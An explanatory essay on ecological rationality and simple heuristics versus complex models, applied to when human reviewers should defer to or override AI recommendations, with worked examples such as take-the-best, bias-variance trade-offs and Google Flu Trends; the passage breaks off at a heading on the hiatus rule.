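# Ecological rationality and the decision to follow or override an AI recommendation

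## What the reviewer decides, and what makes a decision rule rational

Ecological rationality is the fit between a decision rule and the situation in which someone uses it. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his research group began studying it in the 1990s, largely by testing simple rules against elaborate statistical models on the same predictions. In some situations, the simple rules did as well or better. These findings have an obvious appeal for programmers, doctors and civil servants, who now receive recommendations from AI models far more complex than any rule of thumb and must decide whether to act on them. It is less clear whether the research helps them with that decision, because most of it addressed a different comparison.

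### The reviewer's options and errors

An emergency clinician may have ten minutes to assess a CT scan of a patient's head. An AI tool has analysed the scan and given a low probability of acute haemorrhage (fresh bleeding inside the skull). The clinician knows that the patient fell that morning and takes a blood thinner, but the tool had neither fact as input. However, she reads head scans less reliably than a radiologist would, and she has no figures on how often the tool misses a small bleed. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses a tool of this kind to illustrate its framework for human oversight, and lists the risks of the task as missed findings, delayed diagnosis and unnecessary interventions.

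The clinician is a reviewer, the person who must accept, change, reject or pass on an AI system's recommendation. She can defer, which means acting on the recommendation without substituting her own judgment. She can override it and treat the patient as a probable bleed. She can spend some of her ten minutes on a further check, such as rereading the images with the tool's markings switched off. Or she can escalate the case to the radiologist on call. Checking and escalating take time and only postpone the choice, since she or the radiologist must still defer or override. Not every reviewer has all four options. Gaube and colleagues treat authority, skill and willingness as preconditions for any intervention, and a junior doctor may lack the authority to override.

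The reviewer can go wrong in two ways. Overreliance is accepting a wrong recommendation, which in her case could mean an untreated bleed. Underreliance is rejecting a correct one, which could mean a needless transfer or treatment. Researchers have paid more attention to overreliance. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, 13 measured overreliance and 8 measured underreliance. But a reviewer can always avoid one error by freely committing the other, for example by accepting every recommendation so that she never underrelies.

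Both errors occurred in an experiment by Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. They asked 240 people whether the asking price of a used car was reasonable or too high, and gave them advice from a model that was right on 75% of the cars. Participants rejected correct advice on 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice on 9.7%. Since the advice was wrong on 25% of trials, they must have accepted wrong advice on 15.3%. They therefore rejected about 28% of the good recommendations and accepted about 61% of the bad ones. Their accuracy ranged from 62% to 67%, depending on what the screen showed them, whereas accepting every recommendation would have scored 75%. The experiment excluded dealers and appraisers, so the result does not carry over directly to experts.

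A correct final decision does not by itself show that the reviewer judged the recommendation well. Suppose the clinician had already concluded that there was no bleed, the tool agrees, and both are right. Her correct answer does not show whether she can tell good advice from bad. That ability shows only when her first view and the recommendation differ and she must choose between them. For this reason, as Raees and Papangelis explain, 20 of the 22 studies had people answer once before seeing the AI's advice.

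### Bounded and ecological rationality

Expected utility theory is the classical economic account of what would make the reviewer's decision rational. On this theory, a decision maker lists the options and their possible outcomes, multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability, adds up the products for each option, and takes the option with the highest sum. The theory rests on axioms about preferences, such as transitivity, which requires anyone who prefers A to B and B to C to also prefer A to C.

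The social scientist Herbert Simon thought that no organism could meet the economists' ideal of rationality. In a 1955 passage that opens the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, he proposed replacing that ideal with behaviour that fits the information and computing power people actually have, in the kinds of environment in which they live. He called this bounded rationality. He compared the mind and its environment to the two blades of a pair of scissors, because behaviour can't be explained by studying only one of them.

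How closely a decision maker can follow the classical theory depends on what she knows. Under risk she knows all options, outcomes and probabilities, as at a roulette table. Under uncertainty she does not know some of them. The economist Frank Knight drew this distinction in 1921, and Gigerenzer (2019), in *Axiomatic rationality and ecological rationality*, connects it with a limit that Leonard Savage, a founder of modern Bayesian decision theory, set to his own axioms. Savage wrote that planning a picnic or playing a game of chess in full accordance with them was beyond human power. The picnic involves uncertainty, because nobody can list everything that might happen. Chess is what computer scientists call intractable, because no person or machine can work through some 10<sup>120</sup> possible games, even though the players know the rules completely.

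The clinician faces uncertainty rather than risk as long as she does not know whether the tool's probability holds for patients like this one. Her case may look like risk because the tool prints a probability.

Under uncertainty, people often use heuristics, which are simple decision rules that ignore part of the available information. A heuristic relies on cues, observable signs from which people infer something they cannot observe directly. For example, the rule "If a patient on blood thinners has hit his head, have a radiologist read the scan, whatever the tool's score" uses two cues and ignores the patient's age, his blood pressure and the score. According to Gigerenzer and Gaissmaier (2011), in *Heuristic decision making*, testing is needed to find out how well heuristics do in an uncertain world, whereas older views held that ignoring information must reduce accuracy.

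Ecological rationality is the standard for such tests. It depends on how often a rule gives the right answer in a given kind of situation, how quickly, and with how little information, not on whether the rule obeys the axioms of logic or probability. The same rule can therefore be rational in one situation and not in another. Todd and Gigerenzer (2007), in *Environments That Make Us Smart*, give the example of the recognition heuristic, by which someone who has heard of only one of two tennis players predicts that this player will win. The collective name recognition of tennis novices picked the winner in 72% of the men's matches in 2003, compared with 69% for the ratings of the Wimbledon experts. The rule works there because people talk about successful players. It would mislead anyone who used it to compare Chernobyl's size with another city's, because people know Chernobyl for reasons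 unrelated to its population, and in fact few people rely on the rule in that case.

Gigerenzer's case for judging by results rests partly on a literature search he did with Hal Arkes and Ralph Hertwig. In theory, a person with circular preferences should become a "money pump", paying again and again to swap A for B, B for C and C for A. They found over 100 studies of such preferences, none of which showed a person losing money this way. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because only four of more than 1,000 articles on preference reversals, a related inconsistency, had tested for any costs. Gigerenzer himself warns against treating a lack of evidence for costs as evidence that there are none. More direct evidence comes from 133 economists' beliefs about prostate cancer screening. Economists whose beliefs were consistent with the rules of probability were no more accurate than the others.

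Judging a decision rule by its results requires a record of outcomes and an agreed view of how bad each kind of error is. A hospital may have such a record after a year of scans, but a clinician with a single scan does not.

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose heuristics-and-biases programme made heuristics a central topic of psychology in the 1970s, used a different measure. They compared people's answers with the rules of logic and probability, or with established facts, and treated systematic departures as errors similar to visual illusions. In a famous example, people read a short description of Linda that makes her sound like a feminist. Most judge it more probable that she is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. In *The rationality wars* (2024), his partisan account of the dispute, Gigerenzer objects that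 "probable" has several everyday meanings, and that the error largely disappears when people are asked how many of 100 people like Linda are bank tellers and how many are both bank tellers and feminists. Kahneman and Tversky (1996), in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*, answered that he had misrepresented their position and that judgments of frequency also show large and systematic biases. Gigerenzer (1996), in *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics*, replied that he objected to norms of reasoning that were too narrow and to heuristics described so loosely that they could explain anything. The two sides agree more about the facts than their tone suggests. Kahneman and Tversky wrote in 1973, in a passage Gigerenzer quotes, that heuristics "sometimes yield reasonable judgments and sometimes lead to severe and systematic errors", and Todd and Gigerenzer grant that people make mistakes when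 they use a heuristic in the wrong environment. The remaining dispute is over which answers count as mistakes, and whether a psychologist must state a heuristic exactly enough to test it against rivals.

### Judgment, simple rules and complex models

People tend to confuse three ways of reaching a decision. The first is unaided judgment, where the clinician looks at the scan, thinks about the patient and makes up her mind. The second is a simple written rule, applied the same way every time. The third is a complex model, such as a regression with many variables or the AI tool that reads the scans. Part of the confusion comes from the word "heuristic", which in ordinary use covers both a gut feeling and a written rule.

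A study by Wübben and von Wangenheim (2008), which Gigerenzer uses as an example, shows why the distinction matters. The study describes a "hiatus heuristic" that experienced managers use to predict which customers will buy again. They strike off their list any customer who has bought nothing for nine months. When tested, this rule predicted more accurately than the Pareto/NBD model, a standard statistical model that uses more cues to estimate each customer's probability of buying in future. This is a less-is-more effect, in which using more information or computation lowers accuracy even when both are free.

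In the study, a rule applied to every customer without exception beat the model. The comparison did not include a manager who sees the model's forecast for one customer and sets it aside because of a feeling about that customer, so the study does not support the conclusion that experienced managers should feel free to overrule the model.

Most of the heuristics literature likewise tests exactly stated heuristics against regressions, random forests or other machine-learning methods, and Gigerenzer names such competitive testing as one of its principles. A reviewer has to weigh her own judgment against a model's output, and human judgment has done worse against consistently applied rules than simple rules have done against models. She may still use simple rules to decide when to accept, check or escalate a recommendation. These rules would replace her case-by-case impression of the tool, and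 a heuristic's success against Pareto/NBD doesn't show whether they would work better than that impression.

### From predicting the world to judging an output

The reviewer also has something different to predict. She has to judge whether a particular AI recommendation is right, whereas the hiatus rule was applied to customers and the recognition heuristic to tennis players. Gaube and colleagues treat her task as signal detection, in which she collects cues until she has enough evidence to intervene. She can succeed only if the relevant cues are available and she notices them and interprets them correctly. Cues about the state of the world also don't always indicate an error. For example, a patient's drowsiness may point to a bleed, but it suggests that the tool is wrong only if the tool has reported no bleed.

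A formula in *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a paper on the accuracy of people and AI systems together, makes the demand on the reviewer exact. Let *h* be the share of cases that she would get right alone and *m* the share that the model gets right. Where the two differ, let *t* be the rate at which she takes advice that is right, and *f* the rate at which she takes advice that is wrong. On a yes-or-no question her final accuracy is then

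*hm* + *h*(1 − *m*)(1 − *f*) + (1 − *h*)*mt*

The first term covers cases where both the reviewer and the model are right, the second covers cases where she is right and rejects wrong advice, and the third covers cases where she is wrong and accepts correct advice. Suppose she would be right 80% of the time on her own and the model is right 90% of the time. She scores 80% if she always follows her own view and 90% if she always accepts the model's advice. If, when they disagree, she accepts 80% of the correct advice and 40% of the wrong advice, she scores 91.2%. If she accepts only 70% of the correct advice and still 40% of the wrong advice, she scores 89.4%, which is worse than accepting everything. The calculation assumes that she and the model err independently. If they tend to fail on the same cases, she has fewer of the model's mistakes to catch.

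Some findings about predicting the world may partly hold for judging a model's output. Gigerenzer's stable-world principle, his claim that complex algorithms do best in well-defined, stable situations with plenty of data, could help the clinician predict where the tool will fail, for instance after the hospital has bought a new scanner. It does not show that her own reading will be better there, since the new images may confuse her too. Findings about cues are harder to apply. One good cue may be enough to predict which customers will return, but showing that a cue identifies a model's wrong answers takes separate evidence, and people may rely on a cue that does not. In the used-car experiment, Mishra and colleagues showed some participants what the model had concluded from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone. When the two conclusions agreed, seeing them made people more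 willing to follow the advice, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that the advice was right just as often when the conclusions disagreed.

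## Why a simple rule can predict better than a complex model

Much of the evidence that one good cue can be enough comes from tests of a heuristic called take-the-best. Gigerenzer and the psychologist Daniel Goldstein introduced it in 1996 for questions that compare two things, such as which of two German cities has more people. Researchers usually test it alongside tallying, which counts cues instead of relying on one.

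### Take-the-best and tallying

To use take-the-best, a person ranks cues from most to least valid. To find the validity of a cue for city size, such as "has a football team in the top division", the person collects pairs of cities in which only one has a team. If the city with the team is larger in 17 of 20 such pairs, the validity is 17/20, or 0.85. *Modeling fast-and-frugal heuristics* (Wang, Luan and Gigerenzer, 2022) gives the formula as *C*/(*C* + *W*), where *C* and *W* are the numbers of correct and wrong inferences. The person calculates each cue's validity separately and makes no allowance for overlap between cues, even if nearly every city with a team also has a university.

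Three rules then settle any new pair. Under the search rule, she looks at the cues in order of validity. Under the stopping rule, she stops at the first cue on which the two cities differ. Under the decision rule, she chooses the city which that cue favours. If no cue separates the cities, she guesses. Here is an invented case:

| Cue | Validity | City A | City B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposition site | 0.90 | no | no |
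| Top-division football team | 0.85 | yes | no |
| Intercity train station | 0.75 | no | yes |
| University | 0.70 | no | yes |

Neither city has an exposition site, so she goes on to the second cue. Only A has a football team. She stops there and infers that A is larger, without looking at the stations or the universities.

With tallying, she only needs to know which way each cue points. She counts one cue for A and two for B, and infers that B is larger. Tallying also works for a single case if someone sets a cut-off, for example "send the scan to a radiologist if at least three of these five warning signs are present".

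Researchers usually compare both rules with multiple linear regression, which also uses all the cues but gives each one a weight. The weights are set together to bring the predictions as close as possible to the known data, so they account for overlap between cues.

### The contest on 20 data sets

In the 1970s Robyn Dawes and other psychologists found that tallying, which gives every cue equal weight, predicted about as well as regression. Gigerenzer and Brighton acknowledge in *Homo Heuristicus* (2009) that the comparison was slightly unfair to regression. The psychologists fitted regression to one half of the data and tested it on the other half, but did not do the same with tallying. Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1999) cross-validated every method in this way on 20 data sets, ten of them from a regression textbook. Every task was a paired comparison, such as which of two Chicago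 high schools had the higher dropout rate, given cues like the pupils' writing scores.

| Method | Cues looked up, on average | Correct on the data used for fitting | Correct on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |
| Cues in random order | 2.2 | 69% | 65% |

Regression fit the known data best, but its accuracy fell nine percentage points on new data, while that of each other method fell four. On new data, take-the-best was three points more accurate than regression, in a task where guessing scores 50%. That margin is small, but when Gigerenzer and Brighton asked their audiences to estimate the result beforehand, experienced decision theorists consistently put take-the-best 5 to 10 points behind regression. The rule in the last row of the table works like take-the-best but searches the cues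 in random order. It did six points worse, so the order of the cues matters a good deal.

Two features of the contest made the simple rules look better. First, the figure of 2.4 cues counts only the cues used to make a decision. Working out their order takes the whole training sample, so take-the-best saves much less effort for someone who has to discover that order herself. Second, the contest reduced every numerical cue to two values, above or below the median, because take-the-best requires that form. This discards information that regression can use. *Linear Decision Rule as Aspiration for Simple Decision Heuristics* (Şimşek, 2013) later fitted linear rules to 51 data sets. The rules chose correctly in 79% of pairs on average with the original numbers, but in 74% after a median split.

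### Bias, variance and the number of observations

A method overfits when it fits chance patterns in its data that will not recur. Goldstein and Gigerenzer (2009), in *Fast and frugal forecasting*, illustrate this with New York's daily temperatures in 2004. They fitted curves of increasing flexibility, up to a polynomial of degree 25, and used each to forecast 2005. The degree-25 curve fitted 2004 better than the degree-4 curve, with an average error of 4.3°F compared with 5.1°F, because it could bend to follow individual warm and cold spells. But the degree-4 curve forecast 2005 best. Simpler curves gave worse forecasts because they missed part of the seasonal pattern.

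Statisticians explain such results by dividing the expected error of a prediction into three parts:

expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

If the same method is fitted to many samples of the same size, bias is the distance between the average of its predictions and the truth. Variance is how widely the predictions scatter from one sample to the next. Noise is the part of the outcome that no method could predict. "Bias" here means only a systematic deviation and does not imply faulty reasoning as it does in Kahneman and Tversky's work.

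An invented example shows the trade-off between bias and variance. Suppose a simple rule has a squared bias of 4 and a variance of 9/*n*, where *n* is the number of observations, and a flexible model has a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 45/*n*. Noise is the same for both, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

| Observations (*n*) | Simple rule: 4 + 9/*n* | Flexible model: 1 + 45/*n* |
|---|---|---|
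| 6 | 5.50 | 8.50 |
| 12 | 4.75 | 4.75 |
| 45 | 4.20 | 2.00 |
| 450 | 4.02 | 1.10 |

The two tie where 4 + 9/*n* = 1 + 45/*n*, which gives *n* = 12. With fewer observations the simple rule has the smaller error, and with more observations the flexible model does. On average the simple rule is always further from the truth. It wins on small samples only because its predictions hardly depend on which sample its user happened to draw. (The sum holds exactly for numerical predictions scored by squared error. For right-or-wrong answers bias and variance combine in a more complicated way, but large variance still usually costs accuracy.)

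Take-the-best keeps its variance down by ignoring the overlap between cues. Gigerenzer and Brighton tested this by changing only the search rule. For each cue after the first, the altered version recalculates validity on the pairs that earlier cues left undecided. It fits known data better, but on new pairs of German cities it predicted worse than the original and about as badly as the machine-learning methods in the same test. Recalculating validities made the order of the cues depend too much on the sample.

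Tallying has even less to learn, only the direction of each cue, and Şimşek and Buckmann (2015), in *Learning From Small Samples*, calculate how quickly it can be learned. If a cue points to the right answer in 80% of pairs, someone who has seen one pair will get its direction right with probability 0.8. Her expected accuracy on the next pair is then 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, which is 85% of the 0.8 she would achieve if she knew the direction. After three pairs, it is about 0.74. Even for the least favourable cue, expected accuracy after one pair is 83% of the maximum.

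### Situations that favour the simple rules

Early research on equal weights identified three conditions under which tallying matches or beats regression, and Gigerenzer and Brighton repeat them. The cues together explain at most half of the variation in the outcome (an *R*² of 0.5 or less), there are ten or fewer cases per cue, and the cues correlate with one another. Each condition makes regression weights less reliable. A noisy outcome and a small sample leave little evidence for estimating them. When two cues usually occur together, the data aren't enough to determine how to divide the weight between them, and the division hardly affects the prediction.

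Goldstein and Gigerenzer, however, list low redundancy among the conditions that favour tallying, which seems to contradict this. The discrepancy probably arises because the studies they cite compare simple rules with each other rather than with regression. Take-the-best loses little by ignoring cues that repeat what the first one showed, so correlated cues hurt tallying against take-the-best even though they help it against regression.

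The clearest result for take-the-best is that it agrees with a linear rule on yes-or-no cues if each of the linear rule's weights is greater than the sum of all the weights after it, as in 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8. The later cues together then can't outweigh an earlier one. Researchers call such weights noncompensatory. In the city example, weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1 would give A four points for its football team and B three points for its station and university, so both rules would choose A. With weights of 4, 3, 2 and 2, the linear rule would choose B by four points to three, but take-the-best would still choose A.

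Agreement is also certain in two kinds of pair, whatever the exact weights. One is dominance, where A is at least as good as B on every cue and better on at least one. The other is cumulative dominance, which coins can illustrate. Three £1 coins and one 50p coin are worth more than two of each. Knowing that a £1 coin is worth more than a 50p coin is enough to establish this, because the first pile has more £1 coins and no fewer coins in total.

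Şimşek measured how common these structures are in the 51 data sets, which came from fields including ecology, sport and medicine. Strictly noncompensatory weights were rare, appearing in 17% of the fitted linear rules on average and in fewer than 1% in 32 of the data sets. Yet the first cue on which two objects differed led to the same choice as the whole linear rule in 85% of pairs in the median data set with numerical cues, and in 96% with two-valued cues. This is partly because cumulative dominance was common, occurring on average in 58% of pairs with numerical cues and 87% with two-valued cues. A rule that used one cue at a time reached 96% of the linear rule's accuracy in the median numerical data set and 100% in the median two-valued one, but only 51% in the worst numerical data set.

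In this study, the one-cue rule took its cue order from a linear rule that Şimşek had already fitted. The result therefore shows how little of a good linear rule a person needs to copy its decisions, but not how she would find the cue order on her own. A rule that matches the best linear rule can still predict worse than other methods. Gigerenzer and Brighton built two artificial environments in which differences in variance decided which method predicted better. In the first, the weights were noncompensatory, the cues were uncorrelated, and take-the-best had no bias, but the version with the recalculated cue order predicted better. In the second, the cues were equally good and overlapped heavily, and take-the-best predicted better.

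The 1/*N* rule for investment is simpler still. An investor divides her money equally among *N* assets, without using past data. Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal (2009) compared the rule with 14 models that calculate a supposedly optimal division, and none consistently did better. Because the rule involves no estimation, its variance is zero and all its avoidable error is bias. Goldstein and Gigerenzer expect it to do well when returns are hard to predict, the record of past returns is short and there are many assets.

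"None consistently" means a model could still win on some of the data. *In Defense of Optimization* (Kritzman, Page and Turkington, 2010) argued that the optimising models had failed because they estimated expected returns from short recent samples. It found that optimised portfolios usually did better than equally weighted ones when the estimates came from longer periods. This objection fits the account of variance given above. It also means that, for investors, the earlier result is weaker evidence about optimisation in general than about optimisation based on a few years of data.

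### Stronger opponents

Ordinary regression is easy to beat when data are few, because nothing constrains its weights. In *Fast, frugal, and rational*, Chater, Oaksford and colleagues (2003) therefore compared take-the-best on the German cities task with methods from cognitive science and machine learning: a small neural network, two methods that judge a new pair by its similarity to stored pairs, and C4.5, a program that builds decision trees. Take-the-best did better than all of them when training data were limited, and slightly worse when the methods had seen most of the comparisons. Chater and colleagues concluded that the task barely distinguished between the methods and gave no strong reason to prefer take-the-best as an account of how people think.

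Henry Brighton pointed out in 2006 that Chater and colleagues had scored every method on all 6,806 comparisons, including those used in training, which rewards memorization. When he scored the methods only on new comparisons, take-the-best beat the others at every sample size, and a similar pattern held in most of the 20 data sets. This answers the objection about large samples, but the competing methods were still weak. The network had two hidden units, and Chater and colleagues had kept the first settings they tried. They also mention simulations by Magnus Persson and Peter Juslin (1999) in which ridge regression, a restrained form of regression, beat take-the-best on the same cities when data were few, which is when take-the-best should have its greatest advantage.

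Şimşek and Buckmann ran a broader comparison on 63 data sets. Both worked at the Berlin research centre where the heuristics programme was based, so they probably did not set out to make the heuristics look bad. They trained each method on half of the objects in a data set and tested it on pairs from the other half. Logistic regression, a form of regression for yes-or-no outcomes, was right in 74.7% of pairs, a pruned decision tree in 74.6%, take-the-best in 74.3%, a single cue in 73.4% and tallying in 72.5%. Take-the-best no longer led, as it had in 1999, but it was less than half a percentage point behind logistic regression. When the methods were trained on only a handful of pairs, tallying was generally the most accurate.

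Some researchers have kept the simple form of take-the-best but used more computation to learn it. Schulz, Speekenbrink and Meder (2016), in *Simple Trees in Complex Forests*, generated many possible cue orders, kept those that worked on parts of the training data, and let them vote. On the German cities data, the vote was more accurate than the single order of classic take-the-best at every sample size tested. Peltola, Jokinen and Kaski (2019), in *Probabilistic Formulation of the Take The Best Heuristic*, weighted the possible orders by their probability given the data. Their version beat logistic regression on three small data sets. On a larger one, about the fuel consumption of cars, it did worse than logistic regression at every training size except the smallest. In these tests, the simple structure was worth keeping when there was little data, but extra computation improved it, which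 does not fit the idea that less computation is itself the advantage.

### Heuristics as very strong assumptions

Ordinary regression chooses the weights that minimise the squared errors on the training data. Ridge regression minimises those errors plus a penalty, θ times the sum of the squared weights. When θ is zero, the two methods are the same. As θ grows, the weights shrink towards zero and depend less on the sample, so variance falls and bias rises. In Bayesian terms, the penalty is a prior, a belief about the weights held before seeing the data, and a larger θ means a firmer belief that the weights are near zero.

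Parpart, Jones and Love (2018) proved in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors* that tallying and take-the-best lie at the far end of such a scale. For tallying, they assume that the direction of every cue is known and that all the weights are probably small. As the belief in small weights becomes firmer, every weight shrinks towards zero. But a choice between two objects depends only on the ratios between the weights, which approach one. Two weights of 0.004 lead to the same choices as two weights of 4. In the limit, the data no longer affect the weights, and the choice depends only on a count of cues.

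A different prior leads to take-the-best. It suppresses only the adjustments that regression makes for overlap between cues. As this suppression becomes complete, each cue gets the weight it would have if it were the only cue, which is twice its validity minus one (0.7 for a validity of 0.85). Deciding by the highest-weighted cue on which the objects differ is then the same as using take-the-best.

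Parpart and colleagues then varied the strength of the priors on the 20 data sets of the 1999 contest. An intermediate strength gave the best accuracy in all 20, and for the first kind of prior they report this for training samples of 10, 20 and 115 comparisons. They conclude that giving some information less weight is better than ignoring it, and that heuristics do well because their built-in assumptions roughly suit many real environments. When the simulation supplied the directions of the cues in advance, even the regression end of the scale did better than tallying, so regression had lost earlier contests partly because it sometimes got the direction of a cue wrong.

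The earlier invented example suggests that a middle course can help. At 12 observations, the simple rule and the flexible model each have an error of 4.75. If someone averages their predictions and both are biased in the same direction, the average has a bias of 1.5, or 2.25 when squared. Even if the two predictions rise and fall together from sample to sample, the variance of the average is just under 2, so its total error is about 4.2. If they vary independently, the total is about 3.4.

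The 20 wins are somewhat less impressive than they sound, because Parpart and colleagues took the cue directions from the full data sets and chose the strength that gave the best test results. A person with only 20 observations doesn't have that information, and has to use some of her data to choose a strength. In Şimşek's study, which chose the penalty from the training data alone, restraining the weights raised average accuracy by about one percentage point with numerical cues and half a point with two-valued ones, though by as much as 19% in a single data set. *Robust priors for regularized regression* (2020) suggests another way to use the connection, which is to shrink the weights towards those of tallying or take-the-best instead of towards zero, so that the heuristic is a starting point that enough data can correct.

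On small samples, simple rules often predict better than flexible methods that start with no useful assumptions, but they seldom predict better than a method that uses all the cues and starts with good assumptions. For a person without such a method, or without the time to use it, a simple rule may still be the best choice available. The evidence supports a narrower claim than Gigerenzer and Brighton's, which was that where a less-is-more effect holds, minds "would not gain anything from relying on complex strategies".

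### Large training sets and small local ones

None of these contests included newer models for tabular data such as TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on millions of artificial data sets. By Parpart and colleagues' reasoning, such a network starts with a prior, so it need not suffer from the instability that made regression lose the 1999 contest. It may well beat take-the-best on small tables, but results against ordinary regression and untuned networks can't show whether it does.

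A model trained on vast data differs from the regressions of 1999 in the same respect. If the flexible model in the invented example has 45,000 observations, its variance is 0.001 and its error is practically equal to its squared bias of 1. The simple rule's error stays above 4 however much data it gets. The statistical argument for simple rules is therefore much weaker for questions that resemble the training data. In *Why we need biased AI*, Fabi and Hagendorff (2022) want designers to build human-like shortcuts into learning systems, but they accept this point for closed classification tasks with ample computing power and little novelty. They expect the shortcuts to help where conditions change or training data are scarce. Their paper offers arguments and sketches but no tests, and its example of a large model is GPT-3, from 2020.

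A model trained on a lot of data may still have little data relevant to the case in hand. The clinician's CT tool may have been trained on a great many scans, but none from her hospital's scanner or from patients like hers. Suppose this difference raises the model's systematic error from 1 to 3. Its squared bias is then 9, and more scans from other hospitals will not reduce it. A simple rule based on 12 local cases, with its error of 4.75, would do better. If the systematic error rises only to 2, the squared bias is 4 and the model remains ahead. The hospital has to check some local cases to find out which is true. It may then do better to use those cases to adjust the model than to replace it, for the same reason that intermediate priors did better than extreme ones.

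There are even fewer data on when the tool is wrong, which is what the reviewer needs to know. Suppose the hospital has checked 60 of the tool's readings against a radiologist's, and the clinician is considering six possible warning signs, which gives ten cases per sign. If the tool is right 90% of the time, only six of the 60 cases are errors. Regression weights from such a sample would be very unstable, and simply counting the warning signs would probably work better. But six errors are also too few to establish that the signs are related to the tool's mistakes, and if they aren't, counting them won't help.

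## Stable and changing situations

A simple rule can predict better than a complex model when samples are small. Gigerenzer's stable-world principle suggests that it can also do so when the world changes after the model has learned from it. In *One Data Point Can Beat Big Data*, a Behavioral Scientist excerpt from his 2022 book, he writes that complex algorithms are most successful in "well-defined, stable situations where large amounts of data are available", and that human intelligence evolved to deal with uncertainty whether data are plentiful or not.

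Taken literally, the principle compares how well complex algorithms do in stable situations with how well they do in changing ones. They could do worse in changing situations and still do better there than any person or simple rule.

### Three conditions in one principle

The principle combines three conditions that need not occur together. A problem is well defined if the options are clear and people can agree afterwards which answer was right. It is stable if new cases resemble the ones in the data. Problems also differ in how much data is available.

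| Task | Well defined | New cases resemble the data | Plentiful data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a chess move | yes | yes | yes |
| Estimating this week's flu-related doctor visits | yes | not always | yes |
| Recognising a very rare disease on a scan | yes | yes | no |
| Deciding whether vague symptoms need a doctor | no | mostly | yes |

Each gap has a different remedy. When data are scarce, a reviewer can collect more or use a method that needs little. When the world has changed, she needs recent cases, because more of the old data won't help. When the problem is ill defined, she first has to decide what would count as a right answer. Gigerenzer sometimes divides the conditions differently. In a talk on investment reported by Informa Connect, he also listed having few alternatives among the conditions that favour complex methods.

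### Google Flu Trends

Gigerenzer's main example met two of the three conditions. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publish each week's share of flu-related doctor visits, but only in the following week. In 2008 Google announced a way to estimate the share almost immediately, on the theory that people with flu search for their symptoms. Its engineers went through 50 million search queries, tried 450 million models, and chose one that combined 45 search variables in a weighted sum.

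*Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, 2022) reports that the model was fitted to data from 2003 to 2007 and tested on data from 2007 to 2008. Its estimates had a mean correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's. However, correlation ignores a constant error. Predictions of 2, 3, 4 and 5 correlate perfectly with outcomes of 12, 13, 14 and 15, even though each is 10 too low.

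Swine flu arrived in March 2009 and peaked in October. In the years Google had used to train its model, flu was common in winter and rare in summer, so the model predicted too few cases and missed the outbreak. In response, the engineers increased the number of variables to about 160. Between August 2011 and September 2013, the revised model overestimated flu-related visits in 100 of 108 weeks, sometimes by more than 50%. The engineers asked whether their model was too simple, revised it again in 2013 and 2014, and shut it down in 2015.

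Gigerenzer attributes the errors in Google's flu predictions to changes in both the virus and how people searched. Swine flu had different symptoms from earlier strains and infected more young people, and many healthy people searched for it out of curiosity after seeing it in the news. It is hard to tell how much each factor contributed because Google never published the search terms.

Katsikopoulos and colleagues compared Google's predictions with a recency rule, which predicts that this week's share of flu-related visits will equal last week's. The rule requires no estimation and uses one number, which the CDC publishes on Fridays. The test covered every week for which Google's predictions exist, from 18 March 2007 to 9 August 2015. The errors below are averages in percentage points, ignoring whether a prediction was too high or too low. The last column repeats the comparison using the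 CDC reports as first published, because the agency later revises them and a forecaster has only the first version when making a prediction.

| Method | Average error, final reports | Average error, first reports |
|---|---|---|
| Last week's figure | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Regression on last week's figure | about 0.2 | 0.24 |
| Google Flu Trends | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Always predict zero | 1.8 | 1.94 |

The recency rule's error was roughly half of Google's on the final reports and about a third lower on the first ones. The swine flu alone doesn't explain the difference. Google's average error was also 0.38 after the first revision, so the additional variables didn't visibly improve its predictions.

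### Simplicity or adaptability

The economist Castle (2021), in *Commentary on “Transparent modelling of influenza incidence”*, accepts this result but not the explanation. She thinks the recency rule did better because it adapts quickly, and that its simplicity was incidental. Suppose the average share of flu-related visits jumps from 2% to 5%. A model fitted to the old average will be about three points too low every week until someone corrects it. The recency rule will be three points too low only once, because its next prediction starts from the new level.

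Relying on last week's figure also makes the recency rule's predictions noisier, because each one includes that week's chance fluctuation. In the simplest case, the weekly figures scatter independently around their average with variance σ². A model that knows the average has an expected squared error of σ², and the recency rule has 2σ². If the average then shifts by an amount *d* and nobody updates the model, the model's error becomes σ² + *d*², while the rule's returns to 2σ² after one week. The rule is therefore better only if the shift is larger than the typical weekly fluctuation (*d* > σ).

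Another result from the flu data supports Castle. Katsikopoulos and colleagues also tried using the figure from the same time a year earlier as the prediction. This rule is as simple as the recency rule, but its average error was 0.73, almost twice Google's, and it also missed the swine flu. The recency rule, however, lags behind steady growth. If an epidemic doubles every week, last week's figure is always half the true one. In *Reply to commentaries on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"* (2022), Katsikopoulos and colleagues tested versions that carry forward all or part of the latest trend. These reduced the average error only slightly, but the test covered ordinary flu seasons and one pandemic, not weeks of explosive growth.

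A complex model can also adapt if its designers feed it recent outcomes. Castle points out that a highly complex method won the M4 forecasting competition, which used 100,000 data series, and that search data have helped to predict flu in other models. Google lacked a way to correct its model each week against the CDC's count, and the recency rule consisted entirely of that correction. In *Psychological AI*, Gigerenzer describes the flu case as an existence proof that insights from psychology can help in designing good algorithms, which is a more modest claim than a general law about simple rules and change.

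### The hiatus rule

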